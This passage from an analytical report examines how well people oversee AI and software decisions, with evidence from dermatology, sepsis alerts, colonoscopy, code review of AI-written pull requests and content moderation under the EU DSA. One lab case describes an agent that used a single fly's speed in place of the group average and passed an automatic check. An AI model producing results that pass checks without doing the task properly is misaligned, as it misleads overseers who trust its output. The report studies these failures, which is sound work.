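A popular way to help reviewers is to show them where an answer came from. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites the passages it uses. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer.

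CORA raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. With its help, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues used errors CORA made by itself instead of planting them, which makes the bad advice more realistic but leaves fewer cases to study.

In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. Overall, physicians gave up a correct answer in about 35% of the 48 decisions, close to the minimum calculated for the pathologists.

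The study made these physicians judge every source before they answered again, so they were not simply inattentive. The problem may be which sources they saw. CORA chose the sources, and a passage can genuinely support a wrong answer if the reader isn't shown the page that rules that answer out. The insurer's software could cause the same problem in Lind's case by linking to the slow-leak exclusion. The handler would click the link, find the exclusion exactly as quoted, and feel more confident in the wrong refusal. A link to page two of the plumber's report would make the handler less confident in it.

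The 35% can also be read with cause and effect reversed, since a physician who already finds the wrong answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. The study can't exclude this because the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations.

### Reflexive dismissal

Hospital software also warns doctors when they are about to do something risky, such as prescribing a drug that interacts with another, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. Doctors override most medication alerts, and many of those overrides are sensible. A warning that two drugs together can raise a patient's potassium is no reason to change the prescription if the patient has taken both for years and the ward measures potassium every day.

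A high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a low one. Someone has to review the patients' records and judge which dismissed alerts deserved action. Even then, if most alerts are useless, a doctor who dismisses them all without reading will be right most of the time.

Alerts about a patient's condition can be just as unhelpful. Sánchez's review includes an outside test of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

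Suppose a hospital uses such a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets the threshold so that 10% of the patients without sepsis trigger a warning. The model then produces 95 false warnings and about 10 true ones, and it misses the other 40 patients with sepsis. A doctor who opens the chart after every warning will find no sepsis about nine times out of ten.

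Raising the threshold hardly helps. If only 2% of patients without sepsis trigger a warning, false warnings fall from 95 to 19, but true warnings fall from 10 to about 3, so roughly one warning in seven or eight is right. The doctor is interrupted far less often, but almost all the patients with sepsis go without a warning.

A doctor who dismisses all 105 warnings at the original threshold rejects every wrong one, for a catch rate of 100%, but also every right one, for a false alarm rate of 100%. This doctor rubber-stamps dismissals, having learned that dismissing nearly always works, just as Lind's handler learns that approving does. Both save time by not reading, so they get unusual cases wrong.

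More accurate software can cure reflexive dismissal while making reflexive approval worse. If the sepsis model improves, a larger share of its warnings will be true, so each one will be more worth reading. Better recommendations at the insurer make each one less worth checking, as the example of the improved checker showed. In the sepsis example, telling doctors to pay more attention would mostly send them to patients without sepsis, because the model's warnings don't carry enough information.

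### Finding polyps without the machine

Reviewers also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. Colonoscopy is useful for studying skill loss because doctors already have a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer.

Sánchez appraises a study that compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas during these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

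Sánchez treats the loss of skill as a hypothesis to test, since the evidence comes from a single study without random assignment. The patients may have changed along with the technology. If doctors started reserving the AI for people at higher risk, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas to find, and the unassisted detection rate would fall even if every doctor was as good as before. A heavier workload could also lower the rate. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

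The evidence for the AI's benefits is firmer. It raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomized trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. So even if the whole six-point fall is real, patients may still be better off while the AI is running. The fall matters when the system is unavailable, or when a clinic relies on the doctor to notice what the system has missed.

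A lower detection rate could also reflect different changes in the doctor. A doctor used to seeing the software mark suspicious spots may search less actively when no marks appear, but still recognise an adenoma when looking at it. That lapse in attention might disappear after a few sessions without the software. If the doctor can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma even when looking straight at it, recovering that skill would probably take retraining.

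## Code review when AI writes most of the code: logs and interviews

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of who approved what. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's shared code, submitted for approval before it becomes part of the product. Another developer reviews the change by reading it, commenting if necessary, and either approving it or asking for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied these records at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for changes written by AI.

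The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. That left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human reviews also contained less. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about 50%, but that was half of a much larger number. For every 100 pull requests before the expansion, the company later had 310, and the percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

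| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Developers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews with comments, and most of the extra code went through without any.

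A silent approval can follow a careful review. The reviewer may have found nothing to comment on, or the AI tool may have already made the same remark. Silent approvals were also the most common kind of human review before AI wrote much of the code, so AI can't be responsible for all of them.

Reviews with comments were no faster in 2026 than before the expansion. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received such a review took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge before the expansion, 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell in 2026 mainly because fewer went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

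### Were the missing reviews needed?

If reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes, less review should have let more of them into the product. He and colleagues found little sign of this. Developers can undo a merged change with another pull request, called a revert, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature. The similar increase in both suggests that the developers were busy rather than that the changes were faulty.

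Reviewers were no laxer with AI-labelled changes than with others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, changes with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than those without it and were just as likely to get a human review. Scrutiny therefore fell for both kinds of change, which points to workload more than to special trust in AI. However, once nine in ten changes carry the label, the rest may be unusual in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

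Reverts are also a coarse measure of quality. Suppose 5% of changes have a serious defect and reviewers catch 30% of those. Out of every 1,000 changes, 35 defective ones get through, and if developers eventually revert a fifth of them, the log contains 7 reverts. If the catch rate halves to 15%, about 43 defective changes get through and the log contains 8 or 9 reverts. If the share of defective changes also fell from 5% to 4%, the log would again contain about 7 reverts, hiding the drop in the catch rate.

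The company also merges about three times as many changes as before. In the example, 3,100 changes at the lower catch rate would let about 132 defects into the product, compared with 35 over the same length of time before. Most of that increase comes from volume, since reviewers as careful as before would still let about 109 through. A manager could therefore argue that the lost scrutiny did little damage per change, but customers encounter the total number of defects, which a stable revert rate does not show.

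The test based on follow-up fixes is even coarser, because for about 45% of all changes, the same author opens a bug fix in the same project within a week, related or not. He and colleagues also estimate that AI use multiplied the average developer's bug fixes by 2.6 but their total pull requests by only 1.8. They can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

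Neither measure covers outages, security holes or code that is becoming hard to maintain, and some faults take longer than a few months to surface. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-written pull requests, recommends following changes after they are merged and linking what reviewers did to later defects, which would be a much better test.

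The AI reviewers may have made up for some of the lost human scrutiny. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but nobody has published a comparable catch rate for this company's review tools. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects, gives some reason for doubt. In two of the three groups of projects that adopted AI reviewers, reviews became faster but showed no fewer signs of poor reviewing practice. In the third group, these signs became more common and reviews didn't speed up. Poor practice doesn't always mean missed bugs, so this evidence is also indirect.

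### How often people review agents' changes on GitHub

Many open-source projects publish their reviews along with their code, which lets researchers compare thousands of teams. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them.

In projects where the sample included changes by both agents and people, the agents' pull requests went unreviewed less often (29%) than the human ones (35%).

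The two results are compatible because the projects differ. The shared projects account for 9,616 of the agents' pull requests, which leaves 23,980 in the other projects. Of those, 17,840 had no review, or 74%. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

0.29 × 29% + 0.71 × 74% ≈ 61%.

So the high overall figure comes from projects for which the sample contains no human pull requests. Some of these may have only one active developer, who asks an agent for a change and merges it with no colleague to review it. If so, human changes there would go unreviewed too, but the sample can't confirm this.

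The 29% also makes human oversight look better than it was, because Duma and colleagues count reviews by AI tools. Their counts for the shared projects give this breakdown:

| | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People were therefore about equally likely to review agent and human pull requests, and the agents' apparent advantage came from AI reviewers. People's comments differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human changes. Excluding these and other automated commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These totals still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks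 good to me), so they overstate how much people evaluated the changes.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap. Among merged changes that a person wrote with AI and submitted, 79% had no review or comment from anyone other than the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of changes that people wrote alone. But for changes that an AI agent submitted from its own account, the figure was under 2%.

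Part of this difference probably comes from how reviews are counted. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change. If the agent submits it from its own account, the developer's approval counts as a review by someone other than the author. But if she submits the same change from her account, she is the author, and her reading of it doesn't count as a review even if she checked every line.

Contributors with no earlier code in a project received the least scrutiny when they used AI. About 87% of their merged changes had no outside review or comment, compared with 23% for such contributors working without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks. Some of these contributors may also not be newcomers, because the researchers didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, and even the founder of a young project may have little earlier code.

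### More reviews, fewer comments

Humans may review agents' work more often now than when these tools were new. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests in another collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by humans.

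That result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests examined only by their own authors. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Either choice is reasonable, because the developer knows what the agent was supposed to do and didn't write the code, but may have misunderstood the task when giving the instructions.

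*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. Over the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient generally.

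This looks like automation complacency, the explanation Yu and colleagues lean towards, but better code would produce the same pattern. They emphasize that the people who approved more also commented less, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to write. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They point out that the same reviewers became more approving of several different agents, which makes an improvement in one agent an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out improvement in most of them.

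The findings on coverage and on comments are compatible, because a project can start reviewing every agent's change while its experienced reviewers spend less effort on each one. More bad cases would then reach a reviewer, but the catch rate among them might fall, so the number that reviewers stop could rise or fall.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily, and compares early 2024 with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Among changes that a person had reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with evidence of AI use and 46% for those without.

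Reviewers looked at roughly as many changes as before. They continued to review about 80% of changes without detected AI use. Coverage was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors account for it. The researchers also examined 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by the end of the study period.

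Comments per line fell partly because the number of lines grew. The median regular contributor with evidence of AI use submitted 202% more code than in early 2024, or about three times as much. At 36% of the earlier comment rate, that much code would receive almost the same number of comments as before. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with a rate for all contributors, but the result resembles the pattern at He's company, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month.

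Whether the loss matters depends on what was in the additional lines. AI may write longer code for the same task, and routine code needs fewer review comments per line than a subtle calculation. Automated tools may also have taken over comments about spelling and layout. However, Bodkin and colleagues can detect AI use only when it leaves a trace, so the changes "without AI" probably include a lot of AI-written code. This may be why comments on them fell almost as much.

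### Reading the plan or the test results instead

The logs show little of what developers do before they press "approve". For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

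Several interviewees judged an agent's work by its plan. They agreed on the steps with the agent beforehand and then assumed that the code followed them. One said they didn't care what the agent did in between and would "just look at the plan". This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands.

A plan is a weaker substitute for the code than Lind's summary was for her file. The insurer's software made the summary from the file, so the summary could at least have included the decisive fact. A coding agent writes its plan before the code exists, so the plan can't show a mistake the agent makes later.

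Others relied on tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected result in particular cases. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results because they were easier to read than the code. Test results are better evidence than a plan because they depend on the code the agent wrote. But they cover only the cases someone thought to test, and the agent often writes the tests too.

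Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over €100. The agent misreads this as €100 or more, writes the code that way, and adds a test that checks that an order of exactly €100 gets the discount. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. One interviewee was willing to treat the code as a black box that nobody needs to read, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured what the product manager or designer wanted.

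Developers also skimmed. Some looked only at function names or the agent's own summary of its changes. When the agent used a tool or language they didn't know, they often had little choice but to trust it. One developer shipped a feature in the programming language Go after knowing it for less than a month. This developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." That approval would look the same as an expert's in the review log.

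But a developer on a large existing system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues there would later need to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Several people were much less strict with prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. That is sensible under the earlier decision rule, provided the prototype doesn't end up in the product.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary ways of coping, not as laziness. The amount of code made full review difficult, and each time an agent corrected something, developers had to reconsider the whole change in case the agent had altered something else. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The participants were also experienced users who mostly gave agents small tasks, and the shortcuts may work less well when an agent works alone for a day.

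The blog posts and forum discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected give another reason why skimming fails. Posters often complain that AI-written code looks tidy and professional even when it is wrong, so a quick look is reassuring. One described senior developers "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". These complaints don't show how common the problem is, and some of the posts may themselves be AI-written. But they explain how a reviewer could look at every change and still miss the bad ones.

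### The right answer from the wrong fly

Checking the result can fail even when the result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from the authors' fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether AI agents could do ordinary lab work. One task was to analyse how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

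The agent's answer passed the automatic check because it fell within the permitted margin. When the scientists reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

With invented numbers, suppose five flies move at 4, 9, 10, 11 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 10. If it had picked the fifth, it would have reported 16. A reviewer who approves the method because the answer was right may let it run on hundreds of other recordings, where most of the answers could be wrong.

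Reconstructing an agent's steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh give the example of a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record was 7,230 words long. The reviewer had all the evidence, but reading it would probably have taken longer than answering the question with a map and a list of presidents.

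Passi and Singh's conditions for effective oversight overlap with the conditions for an effective veto described earlier. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but did less to help users understand the system and see what it was doing. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies aren't fully independent. However, the laboratory case includes a concrete error, which the interviews do not.

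Ryo looked for a few signs that would quickly reveal a serious mistake. In another task, an agent had to decide from video when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong before the agent started labelling the steps.

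The plot takes seconds to read, but it doesn't show every error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message and the lines still alternate, so Ryo would need to check the frame numbers separately to notice.

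## Content moderation queues: what moderators see and how often they are reversed

Content moderators decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules, but software settles most cases before a moderator sees them. In its EU disclosures for the first half of 2026, TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

A picture or video usually goes through a matching system first. Software turns the file into a short string of data called a hash and compares it with the hashes of items that reviewers have already judged. Meta calls its collections of such items Media Matching Service banks. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains that a bank can delete a match, put a warning screen over it, or ignore it if reviewers have judged the item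 harmless. A bank can check new uploads or search old posts.

If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. A platform might, for example, remove everything that scores above 95%, leave up everything below 30%, and send the posts in between to human moderators, along with posts that users have reported. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes this division of labour, in which software immediately removes what it flags with high confidence and trained reviewers handle the other suspected violations, user reports and appeals. Software typically also sorts the queue by how harmful a post might be and how fast it is spreading, so a low-ranked post can wait a long time.

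The moderator then removes the post or leaves it up, and the person who posted or reported it may be able to appeal. If the classifier confidently removes a harmless post, an appeal is usually the only way to get a person to review it. If it gives a harmful post a low score, someone has to report the post before a moderator will see it.

### A post without its conversation

Calabrese and colleagues ran an experiment with 25 Snapchat moderators. The screen showed one short text, a line saying it had been reported as potentially harmful, and a choice between "violation" and "no violation". It didn't show the conversation, the author or any earlier decisions. Snapchat's moderators usually judge posts with pictures or video too, so their everyday screens contain more. But when asked what made them unsure in their regular work, they named slang, unknown words and symbols, and a lack of cultural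 context.

In another experiment, three people rated the hatefulness of a tweet that told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it 2, 2 and 4. The tweet is clearly a reply, but the raters, like Lind's handler without page two, lacked context. They didn't have the message it answers, which might have settled how hateful the tweet was.

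The speaker also matters, because a slur can be an insult from a stranger but a joke between friends who share the identity it targets. The value of showing moderators earlier decisions is harder to judge. Meta's banks can show reviewers guidance on items that others have already reviewed. This saves work if the earlier decision was right, but otherwise may spread the mistake.

Moderators in the Snapchat experiment took 18 seconds per post on average. When they saw only the text, the fastest moderator averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. At 18 seconds per post, someone who judged posts for six hours a day would get through about 1,200. These timings are for short texts in an experiment, so we can't infer from them how long a video takes or what quota a moderator has to meet. Calabrese and colleagues noted in 2024 that platforms don't publish data on their moderators' performance.

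### The cartoon that stayed in the bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook's software removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and nobody had reported it.

A human reviewer had wrongly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations, and the software then removed identical copies from the platform. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an item enters such a bank, so the second reviewer evidently didn't catch the mistake. Perhaps both took the crest for a gang's emblem, which would be easy to do without knowing about the protests.

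Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers reversed 210. Meta later accepted that the image broke no rule, so all 215 were wrong and the reviewers caught 98% of them, a far higher rate than most of the experiments have found. But each reversal restored only one post and left the image in the bank, where it could trigger the next removal.

The reviewers could therefore overturn decisions on single posts but could not remove the entry that kept causing the mistake. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight worked but systemic oversight failed. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board took up the case.

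The user who brought the case had lost the first appeal. The reviewer on that appeal upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and Meta later accepted that this decision was also wrong. A reviewer who starts from a removed post may look for a rule that justifies the removal, though one appeal can't show how often that happens.

Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, so the public can't tell how many people had the cartoon removed and didn't appeal. The Board recommended that Meta review a banked item again when appeals often succeed, limit how long this takes, and publish error rates for its banks. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find wrongly banked items.

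Matching can also spread mistakes between companies. The digital rights group CDT (2022) noted in its comment to the Board that Meta takes part in a shared database of hashes of terrorist content. The cartoon probably didn't qualify for that database, but a wrong entry could reach platforms whose reviewers never saw the original decision.

### What platforms report in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regular figures on their moderation. Until recently, each platform chose its own format. According to the European Commission, the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026. The common format should make later comparisons easier.

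For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. If the same accuracy held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of the roughly 98 million automated removals were wrong. The reliability of the 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok confirms decisions, since a method that relied on appeals would miss mistakes nobody contested. The figure also leaves out harmful posts that the software never flagged.

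Other large platforms also rely on software, as TikTok does. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms and found that they enforced the vast majority automatically and uniformly across the EU. The study's database has no information on language, so it can't show whether the software does worse in Estonian than in French.

Staff numbers by language are a rough guide to where human review is thin. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024, TikTok had 634 moderators for French and 597 for German, but 8 for Croatian, 6 for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish. That is very roughly one moderator per 110,000 people in France, 230,000 in Estonia and 480,000 in Croatia. Six people are barely enough to keep one on duty day and night, so an Estonian post may reach a moderator who has to rely on a translation.

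The counts have gaps. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that moderators outside the EU also cover languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese. This does little for Estonian or Maltese. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compares reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from late 2024 and early 2025, also found limited capacity for smaller languages.

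### Reversals count only what people contest

Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be different, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have been treated unfairly, and most people whose posts are removed may not appeal at all.

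An invented example shows how reviewers can reverse about 30% of appealed removals even when 97.6% of the software's removals are correct. Suppose the software removes 100,000 posts, 2,400 of them wrongly. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 0.6% of the other users, the platform receives 240 justified appeals and about 586 unjustified ones. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly then reverse 29% of the appealed removals.

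If the platform makes appealing easier and the share of unjustified appeals doubles to 1.2%, the reversal rate falls to 17%, even though the software makes just as many mistakes and the reviewers are just as good. In both cases, 2,160 wrong removals never reach an appeal reviewer. A platform could also lower its number of reversals by hiding the appeal button, so it matters that the European Commission has preliminarily found, according to Slaughter and May, that the ways Meta lets users challenge moderation decisions don't comply with the DSA.

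Appeals against posts that stay up are even more selective, because someone has to notice the post, report it and then object when the platform leaves it up. EU users can take these disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body. Courthouse News reports that the centre reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, said the platforms had failed to enforce their own policies in the overturned cases.

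These cases come from people who cared enough to go to an outside body, so 70% is surely far above the error rate for all reported posts. The ranking of platforms is also uncertain, because one platform's users may bring stronger cases than another's. Still, the figure shows that many clearly contestable posts passed the platforms' own review. It doesn't show whether a moderator read them carelessly, lacked the context, or never saw them because software had already rejected the report.

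Reversals are most useful for finding repeated mistakes. In the Colombian case, 210 successful appeals about one image were strong evidence that the image should not have been in the bank, even though nobody knew how many affected users did not appeal.

### Highlights help professionals, but labels can mislead

Platforms could help moderators by giving them an explanation with each post. In the Snapchat experiment, every moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third came with no explanation, a third with the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted phrases, such as the group under attack and the words that dehumanised it. The researchers deliberately made about one in five explanations wrong, either by attaching them to harmless posts or by giving the wrong reason for removing hateful ones.

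The highlights saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on posts with wrong highlights, so there was no sign of automation bias. The general rule saved no time, and 80% of the moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt.

Like the expert readers who ignored false marks on brain scans, these moderators were experienced, and they knew the platform's policy well. But nine in ten posts broke the rules, so the moderators rarely had to resist a highlight on a harmless post. The researchers also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, and the moderators may sometimes have been right to disagree with those labels.

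People without moderation experience are easier to sway. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) had 454 crowdworkers act as moderators and judge 30 posts, 20 of which a classifier had misclassified. Short explanations written by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, while explanations by GPT-3.5 raised it by 2.4. When GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, the share of participants who judged it correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%.

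Even when every explanation was correct, participants judged only 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts correctly. Explanations also gave participants more text to read and added 4 to 5 seconds to a decision that otherwise took about 11, whereas the Snapchat highlights pointed moderators to words already in the post and saved time.

A fluent explanation can shift people's judgment of whether a post is hateful in either direction. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 explanations for why a tweet was hateful and for why it wasn't. On a five-point scale, people rated non-hateful tweets 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 after an explanation of why they were hateful, and 2.73 after an explanation of why they weren't. Showing both explanations together left the average almost unchanged.

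Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but that figure is less convincing. They compared the majority view of three people who had read an explanation with that of three others who hadn't. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree on borderline tweets even if neither had read an explanation.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from showing several sides. In the study, 450 ordinary users reported illegal posts and had to choose the law each post broke. Some saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws.

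| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 46.0% correct | 86.7% correct |
| Arguments for and against | 74.0% correct | 82.0% correct |

If the measured differences are accurate, the single suggestion produces more correct reports only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. The true threshold may be lower, because the 4.7-point advantage when the AI is right could be due to chance. The single suggestion was faster, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236, so a platform that cares mostly about speed will tend to choose the design that does worse when the AI is wrong.

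Believing that a suggestion comes from AI can also affect people's judgments. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged disputes between customers and merchants. Without suggestions, people tended to favour the merchant in several situations. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers had prepared the suggestions using real moderators' judgments, so the experiment tested good advice with an AI label and provides little evidence of how people would respond to bad advice.

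### The case for letting software decide

The volume of posts is a stronger reason to automate finding violations than to automate confirming them, though platforms usually cite it to defend automatic removal. Checking TikTok's 98 million automated removals at 18 seconds each would take about 490,000 hours, or some 660 people judging posts six hours a day for half a year. At a minute per video, it would take about 2,200 people. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators in the EU, so checking every removal would be very expensive but not absurd. To find those 98 million uploads without software, moderators would have to watch nearly everything users post.

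Checking every removal might still be a poor use of moderators' time. If 97.6% of removals are correct, a moderator would find a mistake about once in 42 cases, and people tend to miss rare mistakes. Checking a sample would take far less work and could reveal a faulty rule or bank entry. Requiring human approval before every removal would also leave harmful posts up for longer, unless the platform hid them until they were reviewed.

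The other argument for filtering is that it spares people disturbing material. Once a reviewer has identified a video of abuse, matching software can remove copies without anyone having to watch it again. Posts that need human judgment can sometimes be made less upsetting. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested software that hid the target of hateful comments or softened their wording. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% with the altered comments and 79% with the originals, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The study could have missed a small loss of accuracy, but the result suggests that platforms can protect moderators without removing them from the decision.

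Platforms have nevertheless been cutting moderation staff. TikTok's EU total fell 41%, from 6,354 in its October 2024 report to 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, although the latest figure is 64 higher than in the previous report. Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today, and has outlined plans to replace moderators with AI. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources, though platforms must enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

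If software takes over the easy cases, a smaller group of moderators could have more time for each difficult one, but the removal figures don't show whether they do. The 5.9% of TikTok's removals that involved a person come to about 6.1 million in six months, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators must therefore spend most of their time on other work, such as appeals, accounts, and posts they decide to leave up. The removal count excludes posts left up, whether a moderator passed a harmful one after three seconds or took five minutes to establish that one was harmless.

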